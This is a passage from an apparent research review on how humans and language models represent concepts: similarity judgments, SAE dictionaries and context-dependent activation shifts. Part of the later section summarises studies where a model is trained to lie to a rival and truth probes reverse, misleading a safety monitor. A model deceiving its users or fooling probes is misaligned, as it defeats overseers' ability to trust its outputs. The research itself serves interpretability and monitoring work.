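They then looked for a short list of properties that would predict the answers. Their method, introduced in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, one for each property. Most are close to zero, much like the code of a sparse autoencoder. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Picking an odd one out means picking the most similar pair, and the probability of picking a pair is proportional to the exponential of its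 similarity. The method found 49 properties without being given any in advance, and people could label them. Some were categories, such as food, and others were about function, material or appearance.

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) compares this version with a later one. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach, given that people disagree. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

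| Version | Judgements collected | Dimensions | Accuracy | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 million | 49 | 64.60% | 68.91% |
| Larger dataset | 4.70 million | 66 | 64.13% | 68.74% and 67.67% (two estimates) |

The original model thus achieves about 88% of the possible improvement over guessing, which is impressive for 49 numbers per object. But the ceiling reflects disagreement between people, and each person is more consistent with their own answers. When the same person saw the same three objects again, the ceiling was 86.34%. This is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their answers. Still, people seem to vary a lot in ways that one set of values for everyone can't capture.

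These results support a fixed list of properties more than they support reweighting. Nobody gave the participants a goal, and the model doesn't change any weights from one trial to the next. For the piano, the sofa and the violin, its formula gives the sofa a 49% chance of being the odd one out, the violin 34% and the piano 18%. The third object affects the choice only by competing with the others, much as Norway drew choices away from Sweden in Tversky's experiment. The published model has no step that weights each property by how much it matters for moving house. Adding one would make the violin the most likely odd one out, at 46%.

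Which item is the odd one out can depend on context. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of "apple", "orange" and "android", where the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. A model with a single fixed similarity for each pair gives the same probabilities for both topics, so it can't account for the change.

The number of dimensions isn't settled either. Hebart and colleagues predicted from subsets of the original data that more judgements would bring it to about 66, and they were right. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as a mixed dimension that became "plant-related" and "green". This resembles the feature splitting seen in larger sparse autoencoders. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, found that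 the variance in the 66 dimensions falls off gradually, following a power law, with no obvious cutoff. They expect a method with fewer constraints to find many more dimensions, though they haven't yet shown this.

A different set of pictures also gives a different list. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports that the same approach, applied to 600 photographs of materials, found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". All of these lists describe things people can photograph. Riesenhuber (2020) suggests in *How the mind sees the world* that the approach could extend to abstract concepts if the experimenters used words, but the 2020 study covered only concrete ones.

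### How much the weights must be able to do

Nosofsky's weights can stretch or shrink a property, but they can't reverse it or mix it with another. This hardly matters for similarity, since two heavy objects are alike in heaviness whether heaviness is good or bad. But it matters a great deal for usefulness, because the same property can help with one goal and hinder another. Heaviness makes a safe a good anchor but a bad thing to carry, so "heavy" needs a positive weight for the first goal and a negative weight for the second.

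Higashi (2026) tested how much freedom of this kind a model needs in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*. The study looked at differences between people, not goals, but the mathematics is the same. Higashi tested a series of increasingly flexible models on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The simplest model assumed that everyone judges alike. The next gave each person their own positive weights on a shared set of dimensions. A third let each person reverse and mix the dimensions, and the last also allowed for individual opinions about particular items, beyond what the dimensions explained.

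Positive weights were enough for faces. In one experiment, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen by similarity. The average of other people's arrangements correlated with a person's remaining arrangements at 0.295. Personal weights raised this to 0.338, while the two more flexible models reached 0.341 and 0.337. Ratings of attractiveness gave a similar result. Reversal did help for artworks. With 100 ratings per person, personal weights improved the correlation by 0.123 and reversal added another 0.021. Most raters preferred figurative works to abstract ones, but 28% tended to prefer abstract works. Far fewer people had that preference in a different group rating the same artworks, so the need for reversal depends on the raters as well as the items.

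So even where people disagree about art, most of the improvement comes from weights on shared dimensions. But Higashi's model learns its dimensions and weights together, so it can learn dimensions that make reweighting work, which may hide some reversals. A dictionary trained beforehand doesn't have that advantage.

Born and colleagues tested changes of context directly. To image models that give each picture a fixed list of 768 numbers, they added a small network that turns a context picture into a matrix A. The similarity of pictures x and y is then xᵀAy, so the context can reweight any direction in the space, not just the original dimensions. In their example, a model without context is given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, people and the new model both pick the canoe.

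Across six image models, adding context raised accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points over a version with a single fixed transformation. The best model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7%. The numbers representing each picture never changed, which looks like strong evidence for a fixed code with a flexible readout.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how Born and colleagues built the task. The original participants saw a central picture and chose the two most similar to it from eight others. Born and colleagues treated those two as a matching pair and an unchosen picture as the odd one out. A model could therefore succeed by finding the picture least like the central one, without comparing the other two. Their formula allows this. If A is the context vector c multiplied by its own transpose, the similarity becomes (x·c)(y·c), and as long as the dot products are positive, the best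 pair is the two pictures closest to the context. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the original task didn't require the two chosen pictures to resemble each other.

Reweighting can also fail because the underlying representation is poor. *Context Matters* (Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues, 2019) trained word2vec on different parts of Wikipedia and tested how well the vectors predicted people's similarity ratings for ten animals. Vectors from 70 million words about nature correlated with the ratings at 0.71, while vectors from all 2 billion words of Wikipedia correlated at only 0.15. Adding 50 million words about transport to the nature articles lowered their correlation to 0.53.

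Iordan and colleagues then tried to improve the general vectors by measuring each animal on 12 properties, including size, speed and furriness, and learning how much weight to give each one. This improved the predictions significantly, but the vectors from nature articles still did best, reaching 0.75 when they were reweighted too. The corresponding vectors for vehicles reached 0.78. Even "size" worked better when it had a separate direction in each domain. A direction from rats and rabbits to elephants and giraffes usually predicted people's ratings of animals better than one from "small" to "huge".

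A dictionary trained on all kinds of text might have the same problem, with directions that fit no single domain well. The comparison is imperfect because word2vec represents every use of "seal" or "duck" with one vector of 100 numbers, while a dictionary for a language model describes activations that already depend on the sentence. BERT, an early transformer, scored 0.42 on animals, better than the general word2vec vectors but still well below the vectors from nature articles. The test used only ten animals and ten vehicles, so the exact figures could easily change.

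### Properties that people create

All of this takes the properties as given, but Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998) argued in *Development of features in object concepts* that people create some of them while learning new categories. They described a dilemma for any fixed set of features. High-level features, such as "has wings", are directly useful but may not represent every object that someone will need to sort. Low-level features, such as the brightness of each point in an image, can represent any picture but may not capture what the members of a category have in common. A dictionary that reconstructs every activation perfectly without explaining any of them has the same problem as the low-level features.

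In a 1997 experiment by Philippe Schyns and Luc Rodet, people learned to sort pictures of "Martian cells". One category contained a blob x, another contained a blob y, and a third contained the two side by side. People who learned the third category last tended to treat it as a combination of x and y, and accepted new cells in which the blobs were apart. People who learned it first tended to treat the joined shape as a single unit, and didn't accept those cells. Both groups saw the same pictures during training, so the order of the categories seems to have affected which features people formed.

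*Finding the Pope in the pizza* (Hummel and Kellman, 1998), one of the replies published with the 1998 article, examined the article's claim that the new features can't be derived from the old ones. That claim is hard to pin down because every visual feature is some function of the light reaching the eye, so every feature is derivable if any function is allowed. The joined blob, for example, can be derived from x, y and their positions.

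Perruchet and Vinter (1998) objected that if learning categories creates features, someone has to tell the learner which category each example belongs to. They presented data suggesting that such labels aren't necessary, and argued that new features are a by-product of attending to the input. A sparse autoencoder is closer to their account, since it also learns its dictionary entries without category labels.

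Others doubted that feature creation was a problem for existing theories. *Flexible feature creation* (1998) pointed out that it seems puzzling only to someone who assumes that people are born with a set of basic features. It added that preschool children readily search for new features when a task requires them. Dawson (2002), in *Feature development, object concepts, and the scope slip*, argued that a system can learn to detect new features while its basic architecture stays fixed. A language model is an example, because training changes what it represents without changing its architecture.

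New weights on a dictionary's existing entries can produce a new property if it is a weighted sum of those entries, but not if it depends on an interaction between them. For example, Medin and Shoben found that large size makes a spoon less typical unless it is wooden. Fixed weights on "large" and "wooden" can't capture this, because large size would then have to shift typicality in the same direction for every spoon.

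There are two ways to fix this. One is to add a new property, "large and wooden". The other is to let the weight on size depend on the material. Suppose size counts for a + b × wooden. Its contribution is then

(a + b × wooden) × size = a × size + b × (wooden × size)

The left side has two properties and a weight that changes, while the right side has constant weights and an extra property, wooden × size. Both sides give the same number for every spoon, so we can't tell from typicality ratings alone which explanation is right. The two explanations make different predictions only if there is a limit on how the weights may vary, because a weight that could depend on anything could imitate any new property.

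### Are all concepts ad hoc?

Some psychologists think that concepts have no fixed content. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan argued in 2015 that all concepts are ad hoc, so that people construct even a familiar one such as "dog" anew each time they use it. By contrast, the philosopher Edouard Machery, in a 2009 book, defined a concept, as psychologists use the word, as a body of knowledge that is "stored in long-term memory and that is used by default" in most thinking about its subject. In his view, knowledge that comes to mind only in special circumstances is background knowledge and not part of the concept.

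As Löhr (2023) explains in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, Machery gives two reasons for this definition. Knowledge that is the same in every context would explain why people categorise things in a stable and regular way. He also thinks psychologists use the term this way.

Löhr rejects both. Behaviour can be regular even if no set of knowledge always comes to mind as a whole, as long as some pieces, such as the belief that dogs bark, are available in nearly every context. And many leading psychologists, including Barsalou, now prefer a more flexible notion. Löhr accepts that stability matters for logic. Nobody could conclude "this is made of wood" from "all tables are made of wood" and "this is a table" if "table" meant something different each time. But the word can keep its meaning while the knowledge people use to recognise tables varies.

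Löhr also notes that Machery's view and the flexible view make the same predictions in most contexts. Both sides agree that people know more about dogs than they have in mind at any moment, and that the situation affects what comes to mind. They disagree about whether some of that knowledge comes to mind every time. Barsalou's skunks, whose smell came to mind in any sentence, fit Machery's definition well, while roofs that can be walked on fit Löhr's better.

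Even if Casasanto and Lupyan are right, people could still build concepts from fixed features. Löhr quotes Rosch as writing in 1999 that people create prototypes "anew each time 'on the fly' from more basic features" or other mental structures. A fixed dictionary might then have no entry for "things to take from a burning house" but still have entries for "irreplaceable" and "easy to carry". To rule out such a dictionary, someone would have to show that the basic features change too.

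### A test for dictionaries

One way to find out is to give each object a fixed code and see whether a simple, goal-dependent readout of that code predicts what people say under different goals. Let z_ik be the strength of latent k in the code for object i, computed from text that doesn't mention the goal. For a goal g, the readout for similarity and the readout for usefulness could be

similarity of i and j = Σ w_k(g) z_ik z_jk

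usefulness of i = Σ v_k(g) z_ik

The goal changes the weights v_k but not the codes. The weights should be allowed to be negative, because a property can help with one goal and hinder another. To decide membership in a category, the usefulness score needs a cut-off. A score with a cut-off can also express some rules that have nothing to do with similarity. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, gives the example of the crime of receiving stolen goods, which requires that the accused had the property, that someone had stolen it and that the accused knew this. If each condition scores 1 and the cut-off is above 2, only someone who meets all three is guilty.

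The readout has to be simple, or it will compute what the dictionary should already represent. A dictionary can easily have 16,000 latents, so with only 190 objects, some set of weights will usually match any usefulness scores exactly, even random ones. The researchers therefore have to test the readout on objects not used to fit the weights, and should prefer readouts that use few latents. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) describes a readout of about the right form, though its weights vary by person instead of by goal. It keeps an image model frozen and learns one weight for each of 1,792 numbers to match a single person's judgements. But it learns these weights from only 100 images per person, so a good fit to those images wouldn't mean much by itself.

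A stricter test would use new goals as well as new objects. If researchers fit the weights to people's judgements about moving house, a good result shows that the code contains information about what matters for that goal, but not that anyone could have found the right weights in advance. People can rank the members of an ad hoc category, such as ways to escape the Mafia, without having seen anyone else's ranking. To do the same, a dictionary would need a rule that turns a description of the goal into weights. Researchers would fit the rule on some goals and test it on others. Born and colleagues' network is such a rule, but it takes a picture instead of a description.

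Some evidence suggests that readouts transfer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that a single linear transformation, trained on the odd-one-out judgements, also improved agreement with people in two datasets that used a different task. However, only the task changed, not the goal.

If the readout fails, other comparisons can help show why. If the same readout succeeds on the raw activations, the dictionary has lost something that the model represents. If a more flexible readout that allows interactions succeeds on the same codes, they contain the necessary information, but new weights aren't enough to combine it. If every readout fails, the model may not represent the relevant property, or people's judgements may be too inconsistent to predict. A readout that doesn't use the goal provides the baseline, since it shows how much of the success is unrelated to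 context.

Suitable data already exist. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 695 students choose the most similar pair from sets of three, drawn from the same 190 objects. Some students judged by appearance, others by function, and others by where they would expect to find the objects. For a parrot, a chick and a tractor, the correct answer for location was the chick and the tractor, because both belong on a farm. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) uses a similar design in which people compare things by either size or kind. Castegnetti and colleagues' desert-island ratings would be a harder test, because a readout would have to produce two almost unrelated rankings from the same 120 codes. These datasets have only two or three goals each, so they are much better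 for testing new objects than new goals.

Codes computed from neutral text may also miss properties that matter only in some contexts. If Barsalou is right that "floats" comes to mind for a basketball only when there is water nearby, a language model may likewise not represent floating when it processes "basketball" in an ordinary sentence. The dictionary could still contain a latent for floating, but its value would be zero, and multiplying it by a weight would not recover the property. To test this, researchers would need to compute the code again with the goal in the text and see whether the latent becomes active.

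## How context moves concepts inside language models

A language model may represent a property such as floating only when the text makes it relevant. Researchers measure what a context adds to a word by subtracting the word's activation in a neutral context from its activation in that context, at the same layer. The resulting vector is the word's shift.

In the earlier example of an SAE with three latents, a word had the activation (4, 5) in one sentence and (3, 1) in another. If the second sentence is the neutral one, the shift is (1, 4). The two codes were (0, 0, 5) and (2, 0, 0), so the shift is five times the third direction minus twice the first. More generally, if e₁ and e₀ are the SAE's reconstruction errors in the two contexts,

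x₁ − x₀ = D(z₁ − z₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

A dictionary that is accurate in both contexts therefore also describes the shift, as some latents getting stronger and others weaker. But it has to be very accurate. Suppose each activation has length 10 and each error has length 3, so the SAE gets 91% of the squared length right. If the two errors are perpendicular, their difference has length 4.2, so the error in describing a shift of length 4 would be larger than the shift itself.

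### Each word moves differently

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared shifts across 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by one of about 1,000 English words. Five other prompts asked for the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it.

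The words moved in different directions and by different amounts. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues plot this result, the direction that best explained the variance among shifts accounted for only 7–15% of it. They conclude that no single vector captures a context's effect. By their account, steering is a useful approximation that leaves out a lot, because it usually adds the same vector regardless of the word.

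The 7–15% figure understates how similar the shifts are. Variance measures differences from the average, so it leaves out any movement that all the words share. If every word moved by the same large vector plus a little random noise, the leading direction would still explain almost none of the variance. Hu and colleagues also measured the angle between each word's shift and the average shift, and their figures correspond to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Random directions in a space this large are almost always nearly perpendicular, while a shift at 45 degrees has half its squared length along the average. A single steering vector could therefore reproduce a good part of the movement. Some of the shared movement probably comes from the wording of the prompts, since the word follows a colon in the neutral prompt and "of", "involving", "by" or "about" in the others.

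The rest of the movement depended on the word. Words that are similar to many others in word2vec (high lexical density) moved less, with rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. Concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Both patterns held in four models at three depths, but they are weak, since even a correlation of −0.41 explains only 17% of the variance in ranks. Concreteness had no consistent relationship with how far a word moved.

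Hu and colleagues then used shifts in one model to predict shifts in another. For example, if the shift of "grief" in Qwen2.5-7B has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the shift of "joy" and 0.2 with that of "hammer", the predicted shift of "grief" in Llama-3.1-8B is 0.8 times Llama's shift for "joy" plus 0.2 times its shift for "hammer". The test used 80% of the words to predict the shifts of the other 20%. In all three target models, the method predicted better than chance how far words moved and how their directions differed from the average. When the researchers shuffled the similarity weights, the predictions were close to useless.

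The method shows that the same words move alike in different models. It also shows that words share some of their movement even after the average is subtracted, and a dictionary needs such regularities to describe many shifts with the same entries. The method requires the word's actual shift in Qwen, so it doesn't predict movement from meaning alone.

These results don't rule out fixed directions. Suppose a dictionary has directions for sadness and joy. When a prompt asks about feelings, "funeral" might move by 3 along sadness, "wedding" by 3 along joy, and "gravel" hardly at all. No single vector fits all three shifts, but the dictionary describes each one exactly. If shifts varied independently and equally along just ten perpendicular directions, each would explain 10% of the variance, which is within the range Hu and colleagues found. Dictionaries have thousands of directions. The results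 count against one direction per context, which a feature dictionary doesn't assume.

Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts are stable because their relations to each other stay the same, and flexible because context moves each one differently. But they mostly measured consistency between models, not between contexts. A prompt could change every relation among the words and still have the same effect in two models.

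### Predicting ratings in context

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether relations between concepts hold when the context changes, in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B a few descriptions paired with the words they described, followed by a new description, and recorded the model's activation just before it named the concept. They did this for the same 1,854 objects that Hebart and colleagues used, and measured how similar each pair was.

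Xu and colleagues compared the similarities from prompts with fewer examples to those from a prompt with 120 example pairs. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. The choice of examples made little difference. Xu and colleagues conclude too broadly that the structure is independent of context, because every prompt set the same task and only the examples varied. A prompt about escaping a fire might change the similarities much more.

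Concepts can also change direction while the similarities between them stay the same. If a context applied the same 90-degree rotation to every activation, the distances and angles between concepts wouldn't change, but a fixed latent would respond to the wrong concepts. Xu and colleagues partly rule this out by checking whether the vector from one concept to another keeps its direction when the examples change, and they report that the results supported their conclusion.

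In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues did vary the task in the prompt. They used human ratings of objects for 52 combinations of category and property, such as the size, speed or danger of animals. For each combination, they showed the model two examples at the extremes, such as a whale and an ant for size, and asked it to rate the other members of the category. They subtracted the ant's activation from the whale's to get a scale vector, and compared each animal's activation with this vector.

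The results predicted people's ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.82 and correlations above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations. The ratings also depended on the property. For example, a cheetah is near the top for speed but in the middle for size. Static word vectors did worse on most combinations.

This shows that a straight line through the activations can order concepts by the property specified in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model has a fixed direction for size, because the researchers built a new scale vector for each combination, and both the vector and the activations came from a prompt that already specified the property. In terms of the dictionary test, they recomputed the code for each goal rather than reweighting a neutral one.

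The success may have a simpler explanation. Xu and colleagues read the activations in the second-to-last layer, just before the model gave its answer, so the scale vector may represent "a high rating" rather than "large". A single direction could then work for all 52 combinations, like OthelloGPT's direction for "my disc". Researchers could test this by using the scale vector for the speed of animals to predict the ratings for other properties.

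### Familiar words on an unfamiliar map

The prompts in these experiments were about meanings the words already had. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead gave 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", a new role by placing them at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They generated a long sequence by moving from each word to a random neighbour, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence. To continue it correctly, the model had to choose a neighbour of the last word.

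Park and colleagues averaged each word's recent activations and plotted the averages on the two directions with the most variance. As the sequence got longer, the 16 points formed a grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. When the words were on a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but nearly opposite at layer 26, which matched their places on the ring. To measure how well the activations fit the map, the researchers added up the squared distances between neighbours:

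E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. This sum reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first learns the map and then uses it to predict the next word.

The days of the week gave a different result. Models already arrange them in a circle, and Park and colleagues used a context that placed them on a ring in a scrambled order. The model learned to predict the new neighbours, but the usual circle stayed in the two directions with the most variance, and the new ring appeared in the next two. This fits a fixed dictionary quite well, because the context added new information without overwriting the old. A latent for "Monday" could keep its meaning while other latents described Monday's place on the new ring.

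*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Andy Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the grid. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that copies earlier patterns. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In these sequences, consecutive words are always neighbours on the grid, so these predictions are always correct and the model doesn't need a map of the grid to make them.

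The same circuit might also produce the grid. It includes previous-token heads, which add information about the last word to the current word's activation. Since each word follows all its neighbours about equally often, its average activation should contain a little of each. Arditi tested this with 16 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. To each word's vector e_i, Arditi added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

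ẽ_i = e_i + (1/n_i) Σ e_j

where n_i is the number of neighbours. One round of this was enough to produce a clear grid.

The four words in the middle have four neighbours each, which makes their similarities easy to calculate. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their cosine similarity starts near 0. After mixing, each word's vector also contains a quarter of each neighbour's vector. The similarity rises to 0.4 between adjacent words and to 0.1 between diagonal ones, but stays near 0 for words that are not adjacent and share no neighbour. These similarities follow from the layout of the grid, although the calculation doesn't represent rows or columns.

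If this explanation is right, the grid appears only in the averages, and fixed directions can still capture the moving activations. Each activation is the sum of a fixed vector for the current word and a fixed vector for the previous one, so a dictionary with entries for "apple" and "the previous word was bird" could describe it.

But the explanation is incomplete. Previous-token heads are active from the start, while the grid appears late, and real heads transform the information they copy. Jack Ransome found that the model also makes some use of the grid (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*). When Ransome edited the activations to remove three dimensions that contained most of the grid, accuracy fell from about 89% to 70%.

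| What the researchers removed | Probability given to valid next words |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Arditi) | about 90% |
| 32 random heads (Arditi) | about 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads (Arditi) | about 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads (Arditi) | about 40% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads (Arditi) | about 30% |
| 3 random dimensions (Ransome) | 89.7% |
| 3 dimensions containing the grid (Ransome) | 69.5% |

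When Ransome removed both the grid dimensions and the 32 strongest copying heads, accuracy fell to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected by chance. Copying seems to account for most of the model's accuracy, with the grid dimensions contributing to it.

Ransome also found that the grid's directions depend on where the words are. Different sequences gave similar directions when the words stayed in the same places, but barely related directions when the same words were in new places. So the model has no general directions for "left" and "up" that it reuses for every grid, and a dictionary trained beforehand could not have entries for them. The dictionary could still describe the activations through the words and their neighbours, but readers would have to work out the map themselves.

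Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies and infers the map. They mixed sequences from a grid and a ring that used the same words, and report that both shapes appeared in the activations, in perpendicular sets of directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. But they used principal component analysis, which always produces perpendicular directions, so that part of the result was guaranteed. When they tested the ring alone, their measure of fit rose from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should fall as a map becomes clearer.

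They also replaced the model's late activations for a ring sequence with those for a grid sequence. The model then favoured grid neighbours, including pairs that had never appeared together in the ring sequence. This shows that the activations influence the prediction, but not that they contain a map. Those pairs could have appeared in the grid sequence, and the model could have copied them from there before the researchers took the activations.

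*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found the same grids in four other models and tested whether the models could use them for more than continuing the sequence. After the sequence, the prompt showed examples of a rule such as "go two places down", and the model had to apply it to a new word. The best results were around 40% on the 4 × 4 grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't too hard for them. Finding a structure in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has given the words new meanings it can reason with.

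### When a truth probe reverses

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge to fixed directions. They found that a conversation could reverse a direction in Gemma 3 27B that seemed to separate true answers from false ones.

To find the direction, they wrote yes/no questions about science and other general facts, with "yes" correct for half of them. They filled in both answers to each question and recorded the activation as the model processed "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

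margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

If the true answer scores 2 and the false answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe mostly rates false answers as truer than true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first tried a short prompt saying that it was "opposite day" and that the model should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After two examples, the margin turned negative for questions the probe hadn't seen. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. The first probe had apparently learned to detect the expected answer, which in ordinary conversation is the true one. So they retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would fail on half of this training data.

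They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma's own answers to the questions changed as follows.

| Questions answered correctly | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
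|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

In both conversations, the retrained probe's margin stayed positive for general facts but turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic. The chakra conversation is a clearer test than the one about consciousness, because people disagree about whether a model could be conscious. A consciousness conversation that Gemma itself took part in had a similar effect, so replaying someone else's conversation wasn't the cause. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed in much the same way, but the 4-billion version hardly changed.

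Fiction had a weaker effect when the prompt presented it as fiction. After the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story barely changed. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations follow the role it is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same.

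If they are right, the direction may have kept one meaning throughout. Someone playing opposite day knows the truth and says the reverse, so a probe for "what this speaker believes" would get every training example right, with or without the opposite-day prompt, and so would a probe for truth. The two probes would give different answers only when the speaker sincerely believes something false, as in the chakra conversation. There, the actual probe reversed on chakras but not on whether sound travels through space. It also changed with each speaker in an argument and did not change for a story that its author doesn't believe, all of which we would expect from a probe for the speaker's beliefs.

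*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this kind of ambiguity can mislead. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to tell an ally whether a secret bit was 0 or 1 and to tell a rival the opposite, and the model lied to the rival every time. A probe trained to read the true bit in conversations with the ally scored 0.006 in conversations with the rival, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the probe always ranks a true 1 above a true 0. This score makes it look as if the model had reversed or hidden the truth.

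The first probe was trained only on conversations with the ally, where the true bit is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so it could have learned either. With the rival, the two are opposites, so the probe's score of 0.006 for the truth is a score of 0.994 for the supposed answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000 on the same activations. That probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have read a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt stated it. Still, the true bit could be read from activations on which the first probe got almost everything backwards.

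Training on opposite day fixes this for one kind of prompt. Nobody has shown whether a probe trained on many role-plays, including ones where the speaker is sincerely wrong, would still reverse in the chakra conversation. Other evidence suggests there may be several truth directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for some factual tasks, truth probes trained with an instruction to judge correctness were almost perpendicular to those trained without it. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Ying and colleagues argue that truth directions range from general ones to ones specific to a single domain. If so, a conversation could reverse one direction without changing others.

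Role-play doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then used a probe to score false claims those people would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model on a character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Prompting also changed the model's answers much more than it changed the probe's scores. The role did have some effect, since false claims the character would have believed scored higher than those the character would have rejected.

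This is hard to reconcile with a general direction for the speaker's beliefs. The placement of the claims may not explain the disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's message and Lampinen and colleagues put answers in the model's, but Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results after moving the claims to the model's side. The length of the conversation could matter more. By the end of the chakra conversation, the model had apparently been making claims about chakras for several turns, whereas a prompt to be Darwin describes a person and leaves the model to infer his views. The two studies also used different models and probes, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

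### Do moving activations mean unstable features?

Researchers who interpret SAE latents usually assume that each one has "consistent meanings throughout the sequence". Lampinen and colleagues think their results make this assumption unsafe. The warning is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it directly because they used probes and didn't examine any latents. Neither did the other studies. Jayabahu and Sturgeon and colleagues also used probes, while Hu, Park and Xu and their colleagues compared raw activations.

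A probe's direction is whatever best separates the examples in its training data, so it may combine several features that usually go together, and the model itself may not use that direction. Suppose a probe adds up a feature for "this agrees with textbooks" and a stronger one for "this speaker would say this". In ordinary text the two have the same sign. In the chakra conversation the second changes sign and outweighs the first, so the probe's output reverses even though both features keep their meaning. A dictionary with separate latents for the two would show that only the second had changed.

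Steering gives more direct evidence because it tests how a direction affects the model's output. Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe on the token just before the answer and added its direction to the activations there. This made Gemma answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but "no" more often after the chakra conversation. The same vector can therefore push the model in opposite directions at different points in a conversation, although the effect didn't reverse in the consciousness conversation.

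Even this could happen with stable features if later layers combine them. Suppose the tendency to say "yes" depends on t × s, where t measures how well a claim fits ordinary knowledge, and s is 1 for a speaker who accepts ordinary knowledge and −1 for one who rejects it. Increasing t makes "yes" more likely for the first speaker and less likely for the second. The feature t measures the same thing for both speakers, but its effect depends on s, just as the effect of a spoon's size depended on its material.

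If "meaning" refers to the inputs that activate a feature, then t has kept its meaning. On Smith's view, a feature's meaning is its use in the network, so t's meaning has changed because the network now does something different with it. In either case, a safety monitor that treats the probe's direction as "true" will accept false claims about chakras. If the direction tracks what the speaker believes, a better label would fix the monitor's interpretation without changing the dictionary. If the network uses the direction differently in different conversations, the label must also specify which conversations it applies to.

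## Why one concept is spread over many dictionary entries

A readout could predict what people save from a burning house by putting weight on "irreplaceable", but only if the dictionary has an entry that is active on everything irreplaceable. Trained SAEs often lack such entries because they spread one concept over several latents or mix several concepts in one. The model may contribute to this, but so does the training objective, which rewards low reconstruction error and sparse codes and has no term for matching the model's features.

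When an SAE fails in this way, training may have missed a better dictionary, or no good fixed dictionary may exist. Toy experiments help separate these two cases because researchers choose the true features themselves. They therefore know that a good dictionary exists, and if the SAE doesn't find it, the failure comes from training.

### Splitting

In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents often replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens starting with "l" and another for those starting with "L". Splits like these do little harm, since anyone who wants the broader concept can combine the latents.

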